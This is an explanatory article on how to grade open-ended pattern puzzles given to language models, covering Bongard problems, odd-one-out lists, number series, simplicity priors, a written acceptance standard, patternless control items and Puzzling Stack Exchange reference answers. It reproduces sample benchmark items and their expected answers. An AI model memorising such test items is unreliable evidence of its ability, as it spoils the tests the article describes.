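# Grading puzzles that have no unique correct answer when testing language models

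## What these puzzles ask and why several answers can fit

In an open-ended pattern puzzle, the solver looks at a few items and states a rule in their own words. The rule describes what the items have in common, what separates one group of them from another, or why one of them does not belong. These puzzles appear in intelligence tests and puzzle books. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to test whether a model can find an abstract pattern from a few examples.

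These puzzles are harder to grade than most tests. A program can mark an arithmetic exam by comparing each answer with a key, but the same few items can share several characteristics, and no key lists them all. Someone has to decide which answers are good enough, and a model's score depends on that decision.

The intended rule is the rule the puzzle's author had in mind. A fitting rule is any rule that is true of every item it should cover and false of every item it should exclude. Unless the author made a mistake, the intended rule is a fitting rule, but there are usually others.

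### The main kinds of puzzle

A Bongard problem consists of twelve simple black-and-white pictures, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver states the rule that separates the two sides. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet researcher, made the first hundred as a challenge for machines. According to the OEBP, an online encyclopedia of these problems, Bongard presented them in 1967. Most papers give 1970, the year of the English edition, *Pattern Recognition*. *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* (Linhares, 2000) identifies that edition as a translation of the Russian *Problema Uznavaniya*.

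The problems became widely known through the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* included a rough design for a program that would solve them, as Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Hofstadter also drew 56 new problems but did not write down any answers.

Some Bongard problems are easy, such as one with large figures on the left and small ones on the right. Others depend on a feature that the solver has probably never had to name. In one example from *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026), the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one. The paper defines a solution as a rule in ordinary language that completely separates the two sides, and it allows for several solutions to a problem.

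In an odd-one-out puzzle, the solver picks the item that does not belong. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes this example from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models: "glass, head, arm, leg, hand, foot". The expected answer is glass, because the other five are parts of the body. But each of the other words is also the odd one out under some rule. Arm is the only word that begins with a vowel, head the only one with two different vowels, leg the only one that spells another word backwards, hand the only one with an n in it, and foot the only one with an irregular plural.

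Solvers are meant to find the word least related in meaning to the rest, which would exclude nearly all of these alternatives, but the question is only "Pick the odd word out". A solver can also pick the expected word, "glass", because it is the longest on the list rather than because of its meaning. A grader who sees only the answer cannot tell which rule the solver used.

In a number-sequence puzzle, the solver usually has to find the next term without being told the rule. After 2, 4, 8, most people would write 16, by doubling. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, point out that 10 also works, if the rule is to add 2 and 4 in turn. So does 14, if the gaps grow as 2, 4, 6. Letter-string puzzles can also have several answers. In one that Mitchell discusses, abc changes to abd, and the solver must decide what xyz changes to. Since z has no successor,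 a solver might wrap round to the start of the alphabet (xya), put a d at the end regardless (xyd), or mirror the change and move the first letter back by one (wyz).

Riddles belong here too, although the answer is a thing that fits a description. The traditional answer to "What has keys but opens no locks?" is a piano, but a typewriter fits equally well.

### Why the items never settle the rule

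With number sequences it is possible to prove that the given terms leave the next one open. Choose any number c as the fourth term after 2, 4, 8, and consider the formula

f(n) = n² − n + 2 + (c − 14)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

where n is the position in the sequence. The first part, n² − n + 2, gives 2, 4, 8 and 14. The second part is zero at positions 1, 2 and 3, because one of its brackets is zero each time, so it leaves the first three terms alone. At position 4 the brackets multiply to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the division by 6 cancels that, and the second part adds exactly c − 14. The fourth term is therefore c, whatever c is.

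With c = 7004, the formula becomes 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988, the example Ghojogh and Ghojogh give. Showing more numbers would not make the answer unique, because for any finite sequence the same construction can add an expression that is zero at every known position and takes any chosen value at the next.

A grader who prefers simple rules can exclude 7004, which nobody would offer in good faith, but not every rival answer. *FACT* (Belcak, Schenker and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests built on integer sequences, gives the example 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. Most readers will recognise the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before it, and write 8. A chemist might just as sincerely write 9, because ethane and propane each have one structural form, butane has two, pentane three, hexane five and heptane nine.

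The same holds for pictures. The OEBP lists what it calls "thoughtless solutions", which exist automatically for every Bongard problem. One is "this is left picture 1, or left picture 2, or left picture 3", and so on up to six. This rule is useless, but it fits because it is true of every picture on the left and false of every picture on the right.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate a more general form of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two statements predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

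The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this does not show that "green" is the more natural word, because someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman proposed that people favour words with a longer record of use in past predictions, a property he called entrenchment. If he is right, a grader who rejects "arm" or 7004 is relying on shared habits of description, since the items themselves do not rule out either answer.

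A rule can leave room for different continuations even when it is stated rather than hidden. Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On* quotes the best-known example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil told to continue a series by "+2" does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says, "But I went on in the same way!" In Ghojogh and Ghojogh's summary, Wittgenstein held that what counts as going on correctly depends on a shared practice of training and correction, and that no formula or private interpretation can settle it alone.

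Philosophers have long disputed how sceptical a conclusion follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) builds its discussion around Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein, which questions whether there are facts about meaning at all. A grader needs only the more modest point that even when the intended rule is written down, people still have to judge whether another sentence states the same rule.

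### How often a rule fits by accident

The rules so far are either deliberate constructions or real alternatives, but a rule can also fit by luck. Suppose a yes/no feature is true or false of each picture as if by a coin toss. Twelve pictures allow 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. The feature separates the sides in exactly two of them, when it is true of all six pictures on the left and none on the right, or the reverse. The probability of a fit is 2/4,096, or 1/2,048. Among 10,000 such features, about five would fit by luck. If the features are also independent, about 1,420 give an even chance that at least one fits.

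A measurement separates the two sides more often than a yes/no feature does, because the solver can choose where to put the dividing line. If ranking the twelve pictures by total outline length, for example, puts them in random order, all six pictures from one side take the top six places with probability 2/924, or 1 in 462.

Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, show an accidental fit of this sort in Bongard's problem 71, where the left-hand pictures contain a figure inside a figure inside another figure and the right-hand ones do not. They gave standard measurements such as position, area and perimeter to a decision tree, a program that sorts items by a chain of simple tests. The tree separated all twelve pictures by small incidental differences in perimeter, without testing whether one figure was inside another.

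Odd-one-out lists are far more likely to fit a rule by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each of six words had some feature, the feature would single out exactly one word in 12 of the 64 possible patterns, or nearly one time in five. It is therefore unsurprising that each word in the "glass" list has a rule that makes it the odd one out. The twelve pictures of a Bongard problem constrain the answer more tightly, and much of that constraint comes from the six counter-examples.

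These figures rest on the assumption that a feature's value in one picture has no bearing on its value in the next. Real puzzles violate this assumption in ways that can make accidental fits either rarer or more common. Bongard chose his pictures deliberately. Depeweg and colleagues note that problem 71 varies the shapes and the number of objects so that narrower rules fail. In problem 21, every left-hand picture contains a small figure, and one contains only small figures. Without that picture, a solver might conclude that a large figure had to be present as well. Such careful selection makes accidental fits rarer than the calculation suggests, at least for the features a person would notice.

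Other features fit much more often than 1 time in 2,048 because they depend on the intended rule. If the left side shows triangles and the right side quadrangles, the number of corners, the number of sides and the sum of the angles each separate the two sides every time.

The coin toss is a generous assumption, since a feature that is true of only one picture in ten would separate the sides about once in 940,000 tries. There is also no list of features to try. Linhares observes that a triangle counts as a single object in problem 6 but has to count as three line segments in problem 91, so even what counts as an object changes with the problem. The figure of 1/2,048 is best taken as a rough rate at which irrelevant features separate the sides by chance, not as an estimate of how many rules a person would seriously propose, which may be small. The OEBP says that people working independently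 converge on the same solution to a good problem, but it offers no data and invites readers to check.

### Four sources of variety

Two solvers can give different answers to the same puzzle for quite different reasons, and the reason matters for grading.

Two solvers may find the same rule and word it differently. Bongard's solution to problem 3 is "Outline figures | Solid figures", and someone who writes "hollow shapes on the left, filled-in shapes on the right" has clearly found the same rule. The wording can differ much more. Linhares imagines an experienced sonar operator looking at problem 64, which has ovals, crosses and small circles. The operator immediately sees submarines heading for mines on the left and for whales on the right. That answer might share no nouns with Bongard's.

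Sometimes two wordings are equivalent only because of something all the pictures share. In problem 3, "there is an outline figure" and "there is no solid figure" are true of the same pictures, because each picture contains exactly one figure, which is either outlined or solid. In a picture with one of each, only the first would be true.

Answers also differ in their level of detail. Bongard's rule for problem 41 refers to outline circles on a straight line. The program that Depeweg and colleagues wrote found both that rule and "outline figures on a straight line", with the same probability. They consider both reasonable because all the figures in the problem are circles. Answers can also be more detailed. For the triangles of problem 6, nobody expects the solver to add that each picture contains exactly one figure, although it is true. But Bongard's own solution to problem 25, "black figure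 is a triangle", presupposes that there is just one black figure. The grader has to decide how much a solver may leave out, and whether the rule that remains still excludes the pictures on the other side.

Third, the answers may be different rules that all fit. Bongard's rule for problem 27 is that the pictures on the right have more outline figures than solid ones. The program preferred a shorter rule, that the pictures on the right have more outline figures than circles. This rule also fits, because it is true of all six pictures on the right and none on the left.

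To tell a rival rule from a rewording, a grader can look for a new picture on which the two answers would disagree. For the right side of problem 6, Bongard wrote "quadrangles", while the program's rule was that the figures have more corners than those on the left. A pentagon fits the program's rule but not Bongard's. The test doesn't sharply separate rival rules from answers that differ in level of detail, since a row of outline squares would fit "outline figures on a straight line" but not "outline circles on a straight line". Graders have to decide which differences count as a different rule, and two careful graders may well decide differently.

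Finally, some puzzles have several correct solutions that can be listed in full. For example, if the task is to find a two-digit number equal to four times the sum of its digits, the solutions are 12, 24, 36 and 48. Any one of them is a correct answer, so grading requires no judgment.

Only this last sort suits exact matching, in which a program gives credit when the answer is identical to an entry in the key. The list is complete, so a number that is not on it is wrong. When answers are freely worded, the program rejects "hollow shapes" because the key has "outline figures". A longer key would catch some common paraphrases but never all of them. It would also have to cover every acceptable level of detail, and rival rules the puzzle's author never thought of. Counting the words an answer shares with the key doesn't solve the problem, because "Small figures on the left, large figures on the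 right" has the same words as the correct answer to problem 2 but reverses the sides.

Graders who read for meaning can score strictly or leniently. Strict scoring gives credit only for answers that state the intended rule, but unlike exact matching, it accepts paraphrases. Lenient scoring gives credit for any rule that fits and that raters find reasonable. Without the requirement that the rule be reasonable, the list of six pictures would also get credit. The table applies exact matching, strict scoring and lenient scoring to the kinds of answers described above.

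| Intended rule | Answer | Exact matching | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline figures, solid figures | Hollow shapes, filled-in shapes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Outline circles on a straight line | Outline figures on a straight line | Reject | Depends on the detail required | Accept, if raters find it reasonable |
| More outline than solid figures (right side) | More outline figures than circles | Reject | Reject | Accept, if raters find it reasonable |
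| Any | It is one of these six pictures | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In practice, researchers often grade somewhere between the two policies. Depeweg and colleagues attempted 39 of Bongard's problems and counted 35 as solved. The 35 included problem 6, where they accepted "more corners" in place of "quadrangles". They counted problems 27 and 49 among the four failures, even though they wrote that one could argue the rule the program selected was as valid as Bongard's. The count would have been 37 if they had accepted the program's rules for those two problems.

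## Setting the standard an answer must meet

Lenient scoring depends on what raters find reasonable. Raters will each use their own definition of "reasonable" unless they are given one, so whoever runs the test should write one down first. A good starting point is the reasons people prefer one rule over another when both fit the puzzle.

### Why some fitting rules are better than others

The most familiar reason to prefer one answer over another is simplicity. After 2, 4, 8, "keep doubling" is a better answer than a cubic formula that gives 7004 as the next number. A good rule is also specific, meaning that it covers few things besides the items shown. "Whole numbers" is a simple rule that fits 2, 4, 8, but it hardly narrows down what comes next.

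Relevance is harder to define. Belcak and colleagues, who gave the example of the chemist continuing the Fibonacci numbers with 9, thought a preference for short rules would be "too artificial" on its own, so their benchmark has two test sets. One contains sequences that a program generated from formulas of gradually increasing length. The other comes from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which collects sequences people have found noteworthy.

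A solver can also ask which rule would make the puzzle author's choice of items sensible. Depeweg and colleagues treat a Bongard problem as an act of communication, in which Bongard had a rule in mind and picked twelve pictures to convey it. Similarly, someone who wanted to convey "even numbers" would not pick 16, 8, 2 and 64, because all four are also powers of two.

### Weighing simplicity against specificity

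These reasons can conflict. "Even numbers" is arguably a simpler idea than "powers of two", but "powers of two" is more specific. The psychologist Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, combines the two considerations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

posterior ∝ prior × (1/size)ⁿ

The prior is how plausible a rule is before anyone sees the items, and the posterior is how plausible it is afterwards. The size is the number of things the rule covers, and n is the number of items. The likelihood, (1/size)ⁿ, is the probability of getting these items by picking each one at random from everything the rule covers. If the rule does not cover one of the items, its likelihood is zero. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula compares rules with one another. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for smaller sets the size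 principle.

In Tenenbaum's example, a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. It accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the learner has to work out which others it would accept. Leaving out 1, there are six powers of two in the range. If the rule is "powers of two", four random draws from the accepted numbers have a (1/6)⁴ chance, or 1 in 1,296, of producing this sequence. If the rule is "even numbers", there are fifty numbers to draw from, and the chance is (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of "powers of two".

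Most of that advantage comes from having several items. After one item the ratio is only about 8 to 1, and each further item multiplies it by 8.3.

Under the size principle, however, likelihood alone will always favour a list of the items, and only the prior can prevent this. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". Tenenbaum mentions an even odder rule, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", as logically possible but psychologically implausible. It covers only the four items, 2, 8, 16 and 64, and its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". No fitting rule can have a higher likelihood, because none can cover fewer numbers than the items themselves.

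The table shows the calculation for four rules. The prior weights are invented, but any weights that strongly penalise arbitrary exceptions would give a similar result.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Likelihood | Prior weight | Share of posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/6,250,000 | 100 | 0.04% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1/1,296 | 50 | 87.5% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1/625 | 1 | 3.6% |
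| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1/256 | 1 | 8.9% |

Treating every rule equally is still a choice of prior. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, and Murphy notes in *Bayesian concept learning cont'd* that a learner who gives them all the same prior cannot learn efficiently. For every set that contains the four items and 32 but not 87, another set of the same size has 87 in place of 32, so the learner would have no reason to expect 32 rather than 87.

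Tenenbaum tested the account on eight people, who rated how likely it was that each of 30 other numbers belonged with the ones shown. When shown only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. When shown 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. When shown 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that always chose the most specific rule accounted for 47%. Eight people is a small sample, and the model had two adjustable parameters, but the comparison suggests that people weigh both considerations.

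### A program that ranks rules for Bongard problems

The formula is hard to apply to pictures. Nobody can count all the possible pictures that contain a triangle, so the rule "triangles" has no obvious size. The formula is also meant for items picked at random, whereas Bongard chose his carefully. Depeweg and colleagues thought the size principle might help their program prefer more specific rules, but they were not sure how to apply it. Their ranking instead uses the prior and a few rules about communication.

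Their program first finds the separate figures in each picture and measures features such as size, position and orientation. It then builds rules in a small formal language. Some words in the language pick out sets of figures (triangles, circles, all figures), some filter those sets (solid, outline, large), and others count or compare them. For example, the rule "LEFT: there exists an outline figure" means that every picture on the left contains an outline figure and no picture on the right does.

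The prior favours short rules, because every step in building a rule multiplies its probability by another fraction. It also favours rules that reuse a step. Suppose the language has ten ways to fill a certain kind of slot. Filling one such slot multiplies the rule's probability by 1/10. Filling two multiplies it by 1/10 × 2/11 = 1/55 if both choices are the same, but by 1/10 × 1/11 = 1/110 if they differ.

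A rule's likelihood is either one or zero. A rule that is wrong about any of the twelve pictures gets zero, and so does a rule that the pictures fail to illustrate. If a rule mentions triangles, at least one picture has to contain a triangle, on the assumption that Bongard would not have meant "circles or triangles" without showing some of each. Depeweg and colleagues write that they could not get the program to work without this kind of reasoning, which removes large numbers of candidate rules. The remaining rules all have the same likelihood, so their ranking depends only on the prior.

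For each problem, the program collects about 300,000 samples and discards the rules that make mistakes. A rule's share of the samples is its estimated probability. In problem 6, "there is a triangle" got 69% and "there is exactly one triangle" got 17%.

Depeweg and colleagues counted 35 of 39 problems as solved, and for each one all three authors had to agree that the program's top rules were reasonable. Some of these rules did not exactly match Bongard's answers. In problem 47, Bongard's rule for the left side is "triangle inside of circle". The program found that there was a triangle inside something and a circle with something inside it, but its language could not connect the two. In problem 79 it found rules for the right side only. The selection of problems also favoured the program, because the authors had left out any that its language could not express or that needed knowledge of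 the world or more advanced image processing.

In the four failures, the intended rule was among the top five on both sides, but another rule ranked at least as high. In problems 27 and 49, the rival rules were arguably valid. The other two failures came from the image processing. In problem 48, the rival rule depended on a processing threshold. In problem 66, the program treated a group of connected circles as a single figure, and so reached what the authors call a reasonable solution for the wrong reasons.

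Given a suitable vocabulary, preferring short rules helps a lot in finding the rule an author intended. It works less well when a short rule is too general. Depeweg and colleagues suggest that if Bongard chose very specific examples, he probably did not want a more general rule, even a much shorter one.

### Choosing items with one clear winner

A test designer can also leave out puzzles whose best answers are nearly tied. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes a test that does this, the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s.

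The C-test starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given series. In the associated probability measure, each extra bit halves the probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than its rival is about 1,000 times less probable. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the C-test uses a computable variant that also counts running time.

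One of the C-test's easier series is a, d, g, j, which continues with m and has a complexity of 9. A harder one, with a complexity of 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between two runs, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other going forwards in steps of two (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. The test includes a series only if no other pattern that explains every letter is close in complexity to the shortest one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that these restrictions left the problem of subjectivity "not completely solved but minimised". People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

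The same filter would remove some of the puzzles discussed so far. It would probably remove the series 2, 4, 8, because doubling and "the gaps grow by two" are both short rules. It would also remove Bongard's problem 27, because of its shorter rival. The remaining puzzles are easier to grade but cover a narrower range. The filter also depends on the designer's search for rivals, and any short rule the search misses will cause problems later.

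### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that changing from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the complexity of any series by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a long series, but puzzle items are short, and it can easily be larger than the difference in length between two rival rules.

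Depeweg and colleagues' program shows the effect on a small scale. Its language has a word for "solid" but can also express it as "high on the colour scale". On the right side of problem 3, "there is a solid figure" got 18% of the samples, and the longer wording got 1%. If the language had no word for "solid", the same idea would have ranked much lower.

Linhares argues that no fixed vocabulary would let a solver replace each picture with a description, such as "a triangle and a line segment", before looking for the rule. Describing first would work only if each picture had one correct description. But in problem 85 a line that crosses another still counts as one line, while in problem 87 the crossing splits it into pieces. The answer to problem 96 is "triangles versus quadrangles", even though the problem contains no triangles in the strict sense, only groups of lines. Adding words to the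 vocabulary would not help, because someone can always draw a shape it doesn't cover. Linhares concludes that the solver has to find the description and the rule together.

His argument about description also applies to simplicity. If the length of a rule depends on the vocabulary used to state it, and the right vocabulary depends on the puzzle, no single measure of length can rank the answers to every puzzle by simplicity.

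Spratley, Ehinger and Miller designed the test in *Unicode Analogies* around this difficulty. Its puzzles use characters from the world's writing systems, and one character can illustrate many concepts, such as a number of dots or an enclosed space. The solver sees five characters in two rows and picks the sixth from four options, with only the surrounding characters to show which feature matters.

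To build the puzzles, the first author labelled more than 2,500 characters by hand, with an average of 2.8 features each. The software rejects any wrong option that would complete an unintended rule, but it can check only the labelled features. Thirty people with graduate degrees chose the expected answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the shortfall may be because the puzzles are hard, but some people may have lost points for noticing an unlabelled feature that made another option just as good. We can't tell from the accuracy figure how much each cause contributed.

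One reply is that a test of humanlike reasoning can openly adopt human preferences about simplicity, so it does not need a neutral measure. In his number game, Tenenbaum modelled the list of candidate rules on the groupings that appear when people judge which digits are similar, so it did not include "powers of two except 32". *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* takes a similar approach, measuring complexity within a model of a person's limited mental resources. A program using this measure solved 28 of the 38 number-sequence problems in an IQ test, more than the average person. The mathematics packages Maple and Mathematica solved 9 each, and WolframAlpha solved 12.

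This reply seems right for puzzles that people wrote for other people, as long as the conclusions are equally modest. A model with a low score may be bad at finding rules, or it may find good rules that people would not think of. The designer also has to say which people's preferences the test is based on. Linhares points out that problem 52 is easy for us because we learned as children to follow arrows, but would be very hard for an intelligence that had never seen an arrow.

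### A written standard

Ranking rules is different from deciding which ones pass. Raters need a standard that they can apply without calculating anyone's prior, and the arguments above support one with four conditions:

1. The rule is true of every item it should cover and false of every item it should exclude.
2. The rule is not a list of the items, either openly or in disguise.
3. The rule is definite enough that someone who has not seen the puzzle could use it to sort new items.
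4. If the task asks about both sides, the answer gives a rule for each side.

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain number series in one sentence. For 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, OpenAI's o3 model answered that each number is eight more than the one before. The last number is only seven more, so the answer fails the first condition. A rater who checked only the first four numbers would have accepted it.

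For the sequence 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that each step adds "an amount from a repeating four-step cycle". The researchers marked this explanation correct. But five numbers have only four gaps between them, so the answer is true of any five numbers and fails the third condition. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, gave the amounts as nine, nine, ten and eight, and the researchers accepted that too. This answer is definite, but it only restates the gaps, so it amounts to listing the numbers.

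A grader can roughly test whether a rule is a disguised list by counting the numbers or other details that the solver was free to choose. If there are as many of these as there are items, the solver could have made the rule fit any items. The formula that continues 2, 4, 8 with 7004 fails this test because it is a cubic, which has four coefficients and can pass through any four numbers.

A rule can contain an exception without becoming a list. Gemini described one of the series, 1, −5, 25, −125, 626, as powers of −5 with a fifth term that is one too large, and Ishikawa and colleagues counted this as valid. That exception accounts for a given number that breaks the pattern, whereas the one in "powers of two except 32" only excludes a number that nobody had shown.

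To apply the fourth condition, graders need to decide whether to accept negative rules. Depeweg and colleagues point out that if "triangles" is a valid rule for the left side, "no triangles" is automatically valid for the right. They excluded negative rules from their program because they assumed that people strongly prefer positive ones. But Bongard's own solution to problem 71 has "there are no inside figures of the second order" on the right, so it would be odd to reject a negative rule from a solver. A positive rule for the second side needs to be checked separately, because "triangles on the left, squares on the right" fails if even one of the quadrangles on the right is not a square.

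The standard sets no maximum length for an answer, because any limit would depend on the vocabulary used. It also doesn't require relevance. "Arm", chosen as the only word in its list that begins with a vowel, therefore meets every condition that applies to it. Whether to accept such an answer is a separate decision, much of which can be settled in advance by telling solvers what kind of rule to look for.

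### Including items that have no pattern

A solver who always proposes a rule will sometimes be right by luck, and a lenient rater may not notice. Mixing in items that have no pattern can show how often a solver makes up a rule.

This was the main purpose of Ishikawa and colleagues' study. They showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series. Of these series, 262 followed a simple arithmetic, geometric or similar pattern, and another 262 followed one except for a single number that was off by one. The remaining 200 were random, and half of those were random numbers in increasing order. The models explained every series, and o3 judged all 3,620 explanations. In a trial on 21 explanations, o3 had agreed with the researchers on whether to accept the answer in all but one case.

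All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. The table shows how they did on the 100 random series that were not in increasing order. An answer counted as a success if it called the series random or gave a rule the judge accepted. In the second version of the question, the researchers added that the solver could call the series random.

| Model | Original question | "Random" offered as an answer |
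| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The o3 results are the most informative, because the same model produced the answers and judged them. It rejected 48 of its own 100 answers as incorrect, so it often gave a rule that it could recognise as wrong when asked to check it. Of the 52 answers it accepted, 28 stated only that the series was random.

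Newer models have since overtaken all five, so these percentages are not a guide to current systems. The effect of the wording matters more for test design. One extra sentence removed most of the invented patterns for four of the five models and did not lower any model's score on the series with simple patterns. If the instructions do not say that "no pattern" is an acceptable answer, a test will partly measure whether the solver treats a pattern as required. The sentence should go on every item, since using it only on the patternless ones would reveal which they are.

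Items meant to have no pattern also need checking. One of the random series was 86, 24, 59, 48, 32. o3's answer was that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, and that the fourth is 24 more than the second. This is true, and the researchers counted it as a success. The second half of the rule is trivial, because any two numbers differ by something. The first half is a coincidence that isn't rare, since three random numbers from 1 to 99 are evenly spaced about once in 200 tries. A set of 100 random series therefore has roughly a 40% chance of including at least one such case.

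Some formula fits any five numbers, so no series is strictly patternless. A control item is one for which nobody has found a rule that meets the written standard, and the designer should search for such rules before using it. Series that nearly follow a pattern are also useful controls. Even when "random" was offered as an answer, o3 succeeded on 94% of the random series but only 67% of the arithmetic series with one altered number.

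Patternless control items can also help check the raters. If raters accept many of the rules that solvers propose for these items, either the standard is too loose or the raters are not applying it, and they are probably accepting empty answers to the real puzzles too.

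## Collecting reference solutions from people

Raters can use a written standard to check a rule against the items. They also need reference solutions, which are written answers to compare with a solver's. These can come from the puzzle's author, a solver whose answer the author accepted, or a pool of many solvers.

Using the puzzle author's rule takes no extra work, but other rules may also fit. An accepted answer shows that someone else could solve the puzzle, though it also leaves out any rival rules. A pool of answers can include several rules, but it takes more work to collect, and a popular answer in it can be wrong.

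### The author's own rule

Strict scoring requires the intended rule, and only the puzzle's author can supply it. Some authors, such as Hofstadter with his Bongard problems, never write it down.

Puzzle authors can also overlook other answers that fit. *Odd One Out* (Khovanova, 2010) gives the list cow, hen, pig, sheep. The expected answer is the hen, the only bird. Some people choose the pig, because pork is the only one of the four meats that isn't kosher. Others choose "sheep", the only word that doesn't have three letters, or "cow", the only word whose letters are in alphabetical order. A grader who has only the expected answer would mark the other three wrong.

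A puzzle's author may, after seeing unintended answers, be happy to accept them. In *The Intended Answers*, Khovanova (2015) lists several readers' replies to a trick question, including "42", as alternatives that are as good as the intended answer.

### An answer the author accepted

On the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, people post puzzles for others to solve. The poster usually knows the solution and marks the correct reply as accepted. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 23,777 puzzles taken from twelve years of these posts. Posters wrote only 298 of the accepted answers themselves, so someone else has solved nearly every puzzle.

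The site's archive held 30,526 questions at the end of June 2026. Sharma and colleagues removed 2,694 that moderators had closed, 4,054 without an accepted answer, and one whose accepted answer was missing. They did not check for themselves whether each remaining question was a good puzzle.

This selection favours puzzles with one clear answer. According to Puzzling Stack Exchange's *What topics can I ask about here?*, an author's solution "must be unique and stand out from any other possible solution". Moderators can close a puzzle with too many possible answers, and the filter then removes it from the benchmark.

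One of the benchmark's authors, who knows the site, estimates that the accepted answer is correct about 99% of the time and that about 5% of the puzzles, or roughly 1,200, still have more than one valid answer. The person who posted the puzzle can accept only one answer but often confirms others in the comments. The archive includes those comments, so many of the alternatives should be recoverable, but Sharma and colleagues left this to future work.

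The 5% figure is an informal estimate for a mixed collection. About 23% of the puzzles are riddles and 6% are ciphers, and a cipher normally has one sensible solution. Only about 7% are tagged "pattern". The share with several valid answers would probably be much higher in a collection of odd-one-out lists.

One riddle in the test set begins, "I'm gone before you know it, yet I go on and on". The reference solution is "Pi/pie", presumably because people soon eat a pie and the digits of pi never end. The two highest-scoring models answered "time", which arguably fits too, but the judge rejected it because it had to decide whether the answer named the same solution as the reference. This riddle is one of 17 puzzles that Sharma and colleagues call the "hard core" because none of their nine models solved them.

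A rejected answer may simply be wrong. For a riddle whose solution is "infinite", one of the same models answered "unlimited". The solution must have a suffix that is "quite unlit", which fits "infinite" because "nite" sounds like "night". "Unlimited" has no such ending, so even a lenient grader should reject it.

### Extracting a short reference

An accepted answer is often a long post that mixes the solution with the reasoning behind it. By convention, solvers on the site put solutions in spoiler blocks, which hide text until the reader reveals it. Sharma and colleagues first used the opening spoiler block of each post as the reference solution, or the first paragraph if there was no block.

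Taking the first spoiler block as the solution was unreliable for posts with several blocks, which made up 90% of the main test set. In about 10% of these posts, the first block was a reasoning step rather than the solution. For one puzzle, the first block was "B and A in a Bacon cipher", and the solution, TRON, appeared three blocks later.

They then gave the puzzle and the full post to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told it to copy out the final answer without justification. If the puzzle had several parts, the model listed the answer to each. They did not show it the answers that the references would later help to grade, so it could not adjust the references to suit them.

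A human reviewer checked 50 of the extracted references and found 46 correct. Two of the other four included explanatory text as an extra part of the answer, which the researchers corrected, and the reviewer could not verify the remaining two. Because the sample is small, the true share of correct extractions could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. On the same 50 puzzles, the spoiler-block method was wrong five times.

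The model extracted references for only 355 puzzles. The short answers released with the full collection still come from the first spoiler block, so researchers should check these answers before using the full collection.

### Changing the reference or the judge

The main test uses 255 text-only puzzles with short answers, and Sharma and colleagues score the answers in two steps. A program first looks for an exact match with the reference, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation, and whether a number is written as "forty-two" or 42. If it finds no match, a model judge decides whether the answer and the reference give the same solution. They also give the judge the full accepted post.

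Exact matching caught only 45–60% of the answers that received credit, depending on the model. The nine models scored between 28.3% and 74.8% with the judge, but would have scored between 16.9% and 42.8% with exact matching alone.

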